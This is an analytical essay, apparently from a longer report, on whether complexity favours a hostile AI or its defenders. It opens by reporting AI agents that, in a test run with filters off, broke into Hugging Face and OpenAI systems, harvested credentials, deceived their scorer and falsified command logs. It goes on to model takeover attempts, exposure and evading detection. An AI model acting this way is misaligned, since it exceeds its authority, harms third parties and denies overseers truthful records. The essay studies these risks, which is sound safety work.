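The agents could all see what any one of them had posted, but the people who could have stopped them each had only part of the information. OpenAI had six weeks of slack before the break-in, but that slack could help only if somebody knew there was a problem. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which AI model the attacker was using. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

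By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. They were finally discovered through an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI, which came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after they had lost access to Hugging Face. Responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, and in the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security tools. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, so the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

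Hugging Face detected the attack much sooner, about two days after the break-in began. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models that sort its security signals helped to flag the compromise. This happened over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests its response had been slower than it wanted.

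Hugging Face's investigators then ran into a problem that nobody had anticipated. They tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The agents were not blocked in this way because OpenAI had switched off its own filters for the test. The investigators eventually used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what Hugging Face says would normally take days.

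This is the clearest normal accident on the human side. The filters worked as designed and the investigators did nothing wrong, but one defence obstructed another. OpenAI's filters also got in the way when Wijk and colleagues began studying the agents' records with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave them an unfiltered version, which they called crucial to their work. Neither set of filters helped the agents break in, and both teams found a way round them. Hugging Face could do so because a capable alternative was available, and it advises other defenders to have one ready before an attack.

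Some defences worked. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The agents' training also sometimes held them back. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). A few agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to join. But such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One reasoned that reporting was not its task, and others could see no easy way to do it.

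### How serious was it?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, considers the incident far more severe than any previously public AI misbehaviour. Writing in a personal capacity in August, she compared it with typical cases from six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see. She felt that, compared with those cases, the agents had come "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

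The takeover Cotra had in mind would start inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and weaken the systems that might detect it. They would then draw in newer, more capable models while the company handed over more of its work to AI. Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step, a lasting hidden operation, within about six months, but she did not predict a takeover by then. She also worried that there might not be another warning as clear as this one, because future agents could hide their tracks better.

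Cotra's figure of 50 per cent is an impression, since no scale measures the distance between cheating and conquest. Her reasons are more persuasive. The agents worked together on a far larger scale than before, pursued projects that continued after individual members had stopped, and put great effort into deceiving the scorer. OpenAI's findings support her on one important point, that some agents stopped thinking about their own exercises and began collecting access and credentials for the group. But the group's projects still centred on passing a test, and a hidden operation of the kind Cotra fears would need an aim that lasted after the test.

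This is a single, extreme incident, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls it the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models. Because safeguards were reduced, the incident is also a poor guide to how the same models would behave in ordinary products. It is more informative about AI companies, which often test their newest models with some protections switched off, and a hostile model might get its first opportunity in such a test.

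Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but only rarely, and weakly, about evading humans. This makes the defenders look worse, because they took weeks to understand agents that left thousands of readable messages and crashed a service. The agents also look more successful than they would have if they had needed to stay hidden, since they could not then have posted so freely, recruited so many helpers or failed so often. Their plan would have been more tightly coupled, as the complexity argument assumes, so the intrusion does not refute that argument for plans that depend on secrecy.

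The agents did learn to falsify some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the outside investigators studied, an agent had made the record of its commands misleading in at least one place. The agents did this to fool the scorer, and the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, and could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

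Their investigation had other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report, though they said they had disclosed any removals that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledged making some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. They found no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

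The investigators still had good coverage of the agents. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had. There was no comparable outside check on the humans. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and the earlier incidents in training were also outside their scope. Public knowledge of the missed warnings, the repair and the unused monitors therefore comes largely from OpenAI's account of its own mistakes. The company said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs.

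## Does complexity favour the attacker or the defender?

The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that two sides can be equally prone to accidents without being equally harmed by them. A small model helps show what the difference in harm depends on. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real risk.

### A model of repeated attempts

Suppose that a hostile AI has to complete n steps, and that each succeeds with probability s. A single attempt then succeeds with probability

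q = sⁿ.

When an attempt fails, there is a probability d that people notice and act on it well enough to prevent another attempt. This is the exposure probability. Otherwise the AI starts again from the first step. Let P be the chance that it eventually succeeds. It may succeed now, with probability q, or it may fail without exposure, with probability (1 − q)(1 − d), and be back where it began:

P = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)P.

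Solving for P gives

P = q / (q + (1 − q)d).

With ten steps that each succeed 75 per cent of the time, q is about 0.056, so a single attempt fails about 17 times in 18. The table shows what happens to this plan at different exposure probabilities.

| Exposure probability (d) | Chance of eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.2% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 1.9 |
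| 0.2 | 23% | 4.1 |
| 0.05 | 54% | 9.7 |

The plan is equally fragile in every row. The AI has about a 6 per cent chance of winning against defenders who catch nine failures in ten, hardly better than with a single try, but it will probably win against defenders who catch one in twenty.

Accidents in the defence can change either d or s. A missed alarm lowers d, and a crashed security program may raise s by making the AI's steps easier. Small changes in s have a large effect on the AI's chance of success because they apply to all ten steps. If s rises from 0.75 to 0.85 while d stays at 0.9, that chance goes from 6 to 21 per cent. Accidents that lowered only d would have to cut it from 0.9 to about 0.22 to have the same effect.

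### When would the two effects cancel?

The odds of eventual success, P/(1 − P), equal q/((1 − q)d). When q is small, this is roughly q/d, so accidents on the two sides cancel out if they reduce q and d by about the same proportion.

Equal accident rates do not guarantee this, because stopping an attack also takes several steps. A sensor has to register something, somebody has to read the alert and understand it, and a person with enough authority has to shut down the right machines. Suppose the response has m steps, each as reliable as a step in the AI's plan, so that d = sᵐ. The AI's ten-step plan then has these chances of eventual success:

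| Reliability of each step, on both sides | One-step response | Ten-step response | Fifteen-step response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 61% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 7% | 51% | 82% |

Making both sides more prone to accidents ruins the AI's chances against a one-step response, makes much less difference against a ten-step response, and helps the AI against a fifteen-step one. In this model, accidents do more harm to the side that needs more things to go right. Defenders can compensate by having several ways to respond. With three independent ten-step responses, any of which would be enough, the AI's chance of success falls from 51 per cent to 27 per cent, although a common-cause failure would undo some of that reduction.

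### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the steps are independent, that the odds stay constant, that neither side learns, and that the AI cannot work around a failed step. It also allows unlimited attempts. Limiting the AI to five lowers its chance at d = 0.05 from 54 to 23 per cent.

Ordinary tasks provide some evidence about constant odds. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that AI agents might fail at a constant rate for every minute a task would take a human. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about one in a thousand ten-hour tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, where success fell geometrically, as sⁿ does. In the rest, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then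 began to fail.

But Ord has since changed his mind. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts, later analyses found that the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on. They used curves of the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^κ),

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, b sets the time scale, and κ = 1 means a constant failure rate. One of these analyses put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. At 0.6, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete about 6 per cent of ten-hour tasks, some sixty times as many as a constant rate implies. Long plans may therefore be much less fragile than they look.

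*Within-task hazards of AI agents* warns that the failure rate may only appear to fall, because the same curve would appear if each task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were harder than others. Those differences still matter for estimates of q. Suppose the success rate for every step in a task is either 60 or 90 per cent, and we think both equally likely. Using the average of 75 per cent for each step would give about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten steps, but the correct figure is about 18 per cent. Interacting failures would lower that chance.

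Learning can help either side. The attacker finds out what doesn't work, and the defender may strengthen a system after a failure without realising that an attack caused it. Being able to retry a failed step without starting again helps the AI most when exposure is unlikely. If each failure has a probability d of 0.05 of exposing the AI, retrying steps raises its chance of completing all ten from 54 to 85 per cent. When d is 0.9, it raises that chance only from 6 to 7 per cent.

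### Who has to succeed every time?

People in computer security often describe a "defender's dilemma", in which the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich (2009) contrasted this with the "intruder's dilemma", in which the intruder has to avoid detection at every step because the defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder to begin a response.

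Both sayings describe what happens when someone has to succeed many times in a row. If a company has 1,000 computers and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of resisting an attack, there is only a 37 per cent chance that they all resist it. But if the intruder then has to take ten steps, each with a 25 per cent chance of exposing it, it will stay hidden throughout only about 6 per cent of the time. If the chance of exposure is 1 per cent per step, it will stay hidden 90 per cent of the time.

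The defender's dilemma fits when there are many ways in, any one of them is enough, and failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. In the model, this means a short plan and an exposure probability close to zero, as when a criminal sends a million fraudulent emails. The intruder's dilemma fits when the attacker still has a lot to do after getting in, and the defenders can see enough to notice and respond before the damage is done. Bejtlich adds that intrusions get easier to notice as they spread. However, security teams often don't own the computers they protect, so they can't always see what they need to.

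Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, by a specialist in detecting attacks, goes further and calls the defender's dilemma a misunderstanding of how attacks usually unfold. That seems too strong for attacks that do their damage within minutes of the intruder getting in. An AI takeover would probably need many steps after the first breach, so the intruder's dilemma fits it better. But defenders may have to detect an intruder more than once, as OpenAI's staff did in 2026.

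### Friction and surprise in war

Military writers have long argued about whether attack or defence is easier. Friction affects both. Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult", and compared this to a traveller who expects an easy last stage of the day but meets missing horses, bad roads and a dark night. In a later chapter, *Offence and Defence*, he still considered defence the stronger form of war, because keeping something is easier than taking it, and the defender benefits from the terrain and from any time the attacker fails to use.

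Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 shows how similar friction can do unequal harm. He crossed the River Niemen with 301,000 men in his main force. Clausewitz estimated that after 52 days about 95,000 had fallen sick or dropped behind, and perhaps 10,000 had been lost in battle. By Moscow, Napoleon had lost 198,000 in total. The Russians who chased the French out suffered at least as badly. They set out with 120,000 men and reached Vilna with 30,000, although few had fallen in the fighting. Napoleon's losses ruined the invasion because he needed a force strong enough to impose a peace. Russia could lose three-quarters of its pursuing army and still succeed because the invaders were already leaving.

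Clausewitz also thought that most attacks weaken as they advance. He wrote that beyond a "culminating point", the defender's counter-attack is usually more violent than the original attack. An AI's attack may not weaken in this way. An army leaves sick men behind as it advances, but an AI that captures computers could run more copies of itself on them. Delay might not help human defenders either, if people hand over more and more work to AI systems while a hostile one waits.

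Defenders can also waste their advantages. Betts (1982) argued in *Surprise Attack* that surprise attacks happen because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. Stalin had plenty of warning before Germany invaded in June 1941, but he thought he could avert an attack by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. Betts had earlier argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganising intelligence services cannot prevent such failures, partly because evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay. In the model, disbelief lowers d even if every sensor works. Histories of surprise attacks may make defenders look worse than they are, though. According to the introduction to an interview with Betts in War Room, a US Army War College outlet, thwarted attacks are far more numerous than successful ones but get less attention.

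Wirtz argues in *Theory of Surprise* that surprise is valuable because the attacker briefly faces no opponent who reacts. The time it takes to capture a town then depends mostly on how fast the attackers can drive there. The Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2018) uses statistics from past battles to rank surprise above everything else that multiplies an army's strength. In the model, surprise raises s for as long as it lasts. Suppose that each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time while the defenders are unaware and 75 per cent afterwards. A ten-step plan then succeeds 60 per cent of the time if the surprise lasts to the end, but only 11 per cent if it wears off after three steps.

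Surprise often wears off fast. The first Japanese aircraft to attack Pearl Harbor apparently suffered few losses, but Japan had lost 29 aircraft by the time the second wave left, about two hours later. At Midway, six months afterwards, American intelligence denied Japan the surprise it needed, and Japan was badly beaten. On 11 September 2001, passengers on the fourth hijacked airliner learned by telephone what would probably happen to them and stopped the hijackers. Wirtz points out that there were too few hijackers to hold the aircraft against determined passengers, but that sending more people to the United States would have made detection more likely. An AI planning a takeover could face the same choice, since extra helpers and computers may raise both s and d.

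In *Backfire*, Helfstein (2011) compared surprise attacks by states between 1950 and 1990. The attacks usually caught the victim unprepared but rarely achieved the attacker's wider aims, and particularly bloody wars followed the most damaging ones. This is encouraging for defenders who survive the first attack, but less relevant if an AI could destroy people's ability to respond before the surprise wore off.

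Wirtz also develops a paradox he attributes to the strategist Michael Handel. The riskier an operation looks, the less its victim expects it, which makes it less risky. In September 1962 the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would not take the risk of putting missiles in Cuba, but it did. The complexity argument could have a similar effect. If the people running AI companies came to believe that takeover plans always collapse, they would have less reason to look for them, and d would fall.

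### When both sides invest more

AI may make both attackers and defenders more productive. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked who benefits when both sides put in more effort. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. On average, the attacker is left with

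A × (N − D)/N

flaws to use. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can use 9. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 90, the number is back to 9, and if each finds all 100 it is zero. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of invasion. When forces are small, the attacker can concentrate on thinly held points, but with enough troops the defender can hold the whole line. Partly because of the cost, France did not extend the Maginot Line, its fortifications against Germany, along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover every opening, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that they can do this against missiles. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works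 90 per cent of the time, then on average one missile will get through in an attack of ten, and ten will get through in an attack of a hundred.

Complexity adds flaws, which makes it harder for a defender to find and fix them all. If a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 80, the attacker will on average find 16 that the defender missed. If the system grows to 200 flaws and each side still finds 80, that number rises to 48. Accidents in making repairs also leave gaps. A defender who finds every flaw but botches 2 per cent of the repairs will still leave some flaws open to the attacker, and more of them in a larger system.

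The model also leaves out the new flaws that developers keep adding during the contest. To win in the long run, defenders need tools that find most flaws faster than new ones arrive. Automated tools have improved a lot since 2019. If they did as well on real flaws as on the planted ones in the DARPA contest, defenders would be well past the halfway point. But they would also have to install the corrections in time, which did not happen at Dhahran.

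Shared blind spots are a weakness when a program's builder and checker have them, but they can help a defender who shares them with an attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders benefit when attackers tend to find the same flaws they do, because the defenders can fix those flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled only a single round, however. They expect the pattern to hold under repeated attacks but did not examine this in depth.

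### Five things that decide the balance

Whether complexity favours the attacker or the defender depends largely on who chooses when to act, who can rehearse, who can retry, who recovers, and how much each side loses from one failure.

Attackers usually choose the time, but waiting can reduce their chance of success. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when to use a cyber weapon that may work only once. Help Net Security's *Equation determines the optimal moment for a cyber attack* gives the model's two main definitions. Stealth is the chance that the weapon will remain undetected and usable after its owner uses it, and persistence is the chance that it will remain usable if its owner waits. Stealth is similar to 1 − d in the retry model. A complicated plan tends to have low persistence. Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel used against an Iranian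 nuclear plant, exploited four unknown flaws in Windows. If an attack needs four such flaws and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of going unfixed for a year, the attack has only a 66 per cent chance of still being possible after that year. An AI that waits also risks being replaced by a newer model with different aims.

Rehearsal is easier for defenders in some respects. Clausewitz thought that only experience could reduce friction in war and that peacetime exercises were a weak substitute. But he also thought that a soldier who had met a difficulty even once was already half prepared for it. Defenders can hold exercises openly, with the people and machines they would use in an emergency. An AI might practise hacking thousands of times in private, but it could not rehearse how governments would react to a takeover.

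An AI may be able to retry some steps of a plan but not others. A failed password search looks like an ordinary fault, whereas a failed attempt to seize a power grid does not. Suppose the AI can retry each of its first seven steps, with a 0.05 probability of exposure at each failure, but has only one chance at each of the last three. It then has an 89 per cent chance of completing the first seven steps and a 38 per cent chance of completing all ten.

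Recovery depends on what each side has in reserve. An AI with copies on many independent computers can survive losing most of them, while one that runs only in its developer's data centre cannot. Humans are spread across the world and can rebuild much of what they lose, but only if the attack leaves them enough time and control to do so.

A single failure could be final for either side. Humans could suffer a takeover that they cannot reverse, and an AI may lose its only opportunity if people expose it. However, other AI systems may make attempts of their own. If each attempt has a 6 per cent chance of success, eleven independent attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one takeover. Catching one hostile AI therefore gives lasting protection only if people use what they learn to make the next attempt harder.

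### The strongest case for each side

The best argument that complexity favours the attacker is that an attacker can look for a simpler plan, while defenders cannot easily simplify the institutions that have to respond. Cutting the AI's plan from ten steps to five raises its chance of success from 6 to 26 per cent, even when defenders catch nine failures in ten. The response may have to pass through several companies and governments, none of which has dealt with such an attack before. Early signs of the attack would probably look like ordinary software faults, and the people who saw them might doubt that anything so ambitious was under way. The AI could keep trying while they responded, and every addition to the defenders' systems could give it new flaws to exploit.

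The best argument that complexity favours the defenders is that no single part of their defence has to be very good. Suppose they catch only one in twenty of the AI's failures, and the AI has a 54 per cent chance of succeeding. If they reduce the success rate of each step in its plan from 75 to 65 per cent, its chance falls to 21 per cent. If they also catch half of its failures, its chance falls to about 3 per cent. A takeover would have to affect so much of the world that later failures would be hard to hide, and defenders could then call on allies. Clausewitz expected most states to help a country under attack because they had an interest in preserving the existing order, and nearly all humans would share that interest if a hostile AI attacked.

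The argument that complexity favours the defender depends on people acting on failures that have not yet done much harm. OpenAI's slow response in 2026 suggests that the attacker may have the advantage in the quiet early part of a plan. The argument is more convincing later, when nobody could mistake a failed step for an ordinary fault, as long as the earlier steps have not disabled the defenders' means of responding.

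## Who gains when something unexpected happens?

Nobody intends a normal accident, but an attacker can look for a dangerous combination of failures and cause it, or wait for an accident that makes an attack easier. For example, within days of CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, criminals were sending its customers malware disguised as fixes. The retry model leaves out these tactics because it treats accidents as bad luck that occurs at a constant rate.

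### Random failures and chosen targets

A well-known experiment shows how much the choice of target can matter. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the even network, every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, so most nodes had about four. The other network grew one node at a time, and newcomers favoured nodes that already had many links. If node i had kᵢ links, the chance that a newcomer chose it was

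Πᵢ = kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ,

which is its number of links divided by the total for all nodes. A few nodes became hubs with a great many links, while most had only a few. The share of nodes with k links fell roughly as 1/k³. This pattern is a power law, and researchers call such networks scale-free.

The three physicists then removed nodes, either at random, to imitate accidents, or starting with the most connected, to imitate an informed attacker. After each removal they measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes. In the scale-free network, removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random made no difference, but removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled the distance. The network broke into small pieces once the attack had removed about 18 per cent of its nodes. In the even network, it hardly mattered how they chose the nodes, and the network broke up after losing about 28 per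 cent. They also tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5 per cent at random had no effect, whereas removing the most connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled the distance.

Most nodes in a scale-free network have few links, so a random failure usually hits one that hardly matters. The few nodes with many links are valuable targets for an attacker. HPCwire (2000) quoted Barabási as saying that the Internet was very hard to kill, "but if you know something about the system then you could".

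The exact percentages need some caution. *Nature* printed an *Erratum* to the paper (2001), and a formula in a later review by two of its authors, Albert and Barabási's *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, implies that an even network with four links per node would survive random losses of up to 75 per cent. In *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009) confirmed the basic contrast but called it "much less striking than generally thought". They found that attacks also break up even networks sooner than random failures do. When they counted lost links instead of lost nodes, scale-free networks were no more fragile than even ones, because removing a hub also removes all its links.

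### Does real infrastructure have hubs like these?

Many real networks do not fit the model. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 network data sets and found the strongest evidence of a scale-free pattern in 4 per cent and the weakest in 52 per cent. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that the pattern is not so rare if the definition allows for noise in real data. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks clearer terms would settle much of the dispute. For security, the exact shape of the curve matters less than whether losing a few parts would stop the rest from working.

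On that question, the Internet's routers are reassuring. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, built two model networks whose nodes had identical numbers of links. One had its hubs at the centre and the other had them at the edge. A router can handle only so much traffic, so the central hubs became bottlenecks, and that network carried less than a hundredth as much as the other. Engineers therefore build the core of the Internet from routers with a few very fast links. Routers with many links sit near the edge, where losing one affects only local users. (Albert and colleagues had mapped the connections between whole networks, not individual routers, so the two studies did not examine quite the same thing.)

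Doyle and colleagues found that the Internet's rules for handling traffic let it work around parts that "fail off", or drop out, whether because of an accident or an attack. It is much more vulnerable to parts that "fail on", meaning that they keep running but do harm, as a hijacked computer does when it spreads a worm. A hostile AI would be a part that fails on, so backups and rerouting would do little to stop it and might even carry its messages.

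An attacker who misunderstands an electricity grid can do less damage than one who picks targets at random. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated blackouts in 40 areas of the eastern American grid. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power cut off 72 per cent of demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random nodes and 5 per cent for the ten that carried the least. A year earlier, other researchers had argued from a simpler model that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could be disproportionately damaging. Those researchers measured load differently, but in these simulations an attacker who targeted the most lightly loaded nodes would have cut off only a quarter as much demand as one who chose nodes at random.

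### Robust yet fragile

Defenders can create weak points by preparing well for the dangers they expect. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, illustrated this with a model forest in which sparks land more often in some places than others. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it, so the designer leaves gaps as firebreaks. The best designs concentrate the breaks where sparks are common. The forest survives ordinary fires very well, but it does badly if the sparks start landing elsewhere or if a single tree grows in a firebreak.

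To see the trade-off in a simplified version, suppose a forest has 180 trees, half in the west and half in the east, and enough firebreaks to divide it into twelve blocks. Nine fires in ten start in the west. The design that loses the fewest trees on average has nine blocks of 10 trees in the west and three blocks of 30 in the east. The alternative is twelve blocks of 15.

| Where fires start | Average loss, breaks matched to past fires | Average loss, equal blocks |
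|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten in the west, as before | 12 trees | 15 trees |
| Equally often in the west and the east | 20 trees | 15 trees |
| Wherever an arsonist can do the most damage | 30 trees | 15 trees |

Matching the firebreaks to past fires saves three trees per fire, but it doubles what an arsonist can burn. In the middle row, the loss rises from 12 trees to 20 because the world has changed, and nobody gains from it.

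Security teams and AI companies also prepare mostly for the attacks and failures they have already seen, so a good record against familiar attacks is weak evidence about a new kind. But designers can choose less finely tuned designs. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman and Girvan, 2002) shows that a forest designed to avoid total ruin is more robust than one designed only for the best average yield. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) models a forest divided among landowners who each protect their own plots. With enough owners, the forest can still resist the expected fires without becoming very fragile when fires start in different places. Human institutions resemble this divided forest more than a single optimised design, although shared software can undo some of the benefit by creating a common-cause failure.

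### Attacks that surprised their makers

Judging by these models, surprises generally help attackers while they are still choosing what to exploit. Once an attack has begun, the attacker also has to cope with events that nobody planned.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early Internet. He meant it to spread quietly. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake a yes to keep it out, so he made it install another copy one time in seven even when the answer was yes. This was so often that machines filled up with copies and stopped working. The worm hit perhaps 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the Internet by a rough estimate. Morris and a friend arranged for an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the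 network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

Morris gained nothing, and a jury convicted him in 1990. His mistake exposed the worm but also did most of the harm. If the worm had worked as he intended, it would have used few resources and might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The accident therefore both helped and hurt the victims, whereas in the complexity argument an attacker's accident is good for them.

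NotPetya is a less clear case. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid this program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but it destroyed data whether or not the victim paid. It badly damaged Ukrainian companies and public services, then spread through the internal networks of multinationals such as the Danish shipping company Maersk. It also reached Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. American officials estimated the total damage at more than 10 billion dollars. The attackers may not have intended the wider spread, or may not have cared about it. Even if they lost control of the program, it still damaged Ukraine, their main target. An accident did help Maersk recover. The company lost nearly all the servers that controlled access to its network, but a power cut had taken one in Ghana offline, and Maersk used the data on it to rebuild.

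The XZ Utils case is the best support for the complexity argument, because a patient and skilful plan failed through a side effect that its maker had not removed. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of this compression software, which many Linux systems use, and then hid a backdoor in it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing the speed of a database, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He investigated and found the backdoor, which had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most servers run. Freund had not been looking for a backdoor, and he remarked on how many coincidences the discovery had needed.

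The case suggests why a plan that touches many people is vulnerable to chance, though we can't infer that backdoors are usually caught this way, because nobody can count the ones that remain hidden. If 10,000 people use a system and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing something wrong, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will. That person also has to do something about it, as Freund did. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' notes in May 2026 did not prevent what followed.

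### How much does an attacker have to know?

An attacker who wants to exploit an interaction between parts of a system has to find it first. If the operators cannot predict how their own system will behave, an outsider usually cannot either, unless it can experiment.

The number of possible combinations makes it risky to search for a dangerous one by experiment. A system with 100 parts has 161,700 combinations of three. Suppose that ten of these would cause a disaster if all three parts failed together, and that an attacker tests combinations at random. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the attacker, the attacker has about a 6 per cent chance of finding a dangerous combination first. If the chance of exposure is 1 in 100,000, that rises to about 86 per cent. An attacker with its own copy of the software can test in private until it succeeds, but that does not help with combinations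 that involve people and institutions.

Tests also help only if the attacker can see the results, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could not see how the scorer had judged their answers. A more capable AI could run fewer tests by reasoning about which combinations are likely to be dangerous, but the grid simulations show that reasoning from a bad model can be worse than guessing.

Waiting for an accident requires less knowledge of how the parts interact, but the attacker has to notice the accident and be ready to use it. The criminals who exploited the CrowdStrike outage could easily notice it because it was worldwide news. An outsider would find it much harder to notice a brief failure in a company's internal monitoring, though an AI working inside the company might not.

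### Catastrophe without a plot

So far every surprise has helped or harmed somebody's plan. But an accident can be a catastrophe even if it serves nobody. Suppose that an AI's plot succeeds with probability s, and that a failed plot still causes a catastrophe by accident with probability h. The chance of catastrophe from an attempt is then

s + (1 − s)h.

If s is 6 per cent and h is 5 per cent, this comes to about 11 per cent. If complexity cuts s to 1 per cent and leaves h unchanged, the total is still about 6 per cent. If the same complexity also doubles h, by letting the damage spread further, the total returns to about 11 per cent, so people are no safer even though the plot is much less likely to succeed. These figures are illustrative and leave out accidents that happen when there is no plot.

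Earlier writers applied Perrow's theory to AI systems that do harm by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, extend this kind of reasoning to civilisation as a whole. They argue that an AI catastrophe would not require a conscious or hostile machine. It could also come from people misusing AI, from organisations in which no one has a full view of the danger, or from competitors who each release systems sooner than they would like. The paper sets out a possible sequence:

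1. AI starts a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.
6. People cannot preserve or rebuild what they need to recover.
7. Humanity dies out, or permanently loses its civilisation or its control over the future.

The paper argues most fully for the start of this sequence. An AI can do harm without malice because its developers have to give it a measurable goal, and that goal may leave out something important. Sienicki and Sienicki prove a limited guarantee. If every available option's score under the stated goal is within ε of its true value, then the option with the highest score is worth at most 2ε less than the best one. With scores out of 100 and errors of at most 3 points, the loss is at most 6 points. The guarantee fails if the errors are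 small only for the options that developers have tested. An AI that searches widely for high scores may then choose an untested option because the error in its score makes it look best.

An AI with no hostile aim can still search for gaps between what its developers asked for and what they wanted, much as an attacker searches for a network's hubs. This blurs the line between random failure and targeted attack. The AI's accidents may therefore be more frequent or more damaging than a record of ordinary breakdowns would suggest.

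The case for the third step is more general. The paper distinguishes common-cause failures from failures that spread from one service to another, and explains how each could happen. A power failure, for instance, might interrupt communications and make repairs harder to coordinate. But the paper does not predict that this will happen, or establish that such a combination of failures is more likely than a single direct disaster.

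The sequence as a whole is only an illustration. Sienicki and Sienicki write that each transition needs its own argument, that some could happen together, and that a catastrophe need not pass through them all in this order. They cite Perrow as a reason to study interacting failures, but say that his work does not validate their equation for how risks might combine. The numbers in that equation are not measured, and the paper gives no probability of extinction. It makes a good case that we may not be safe even if there is no plot, but it cannot show how large the remaining danger is.

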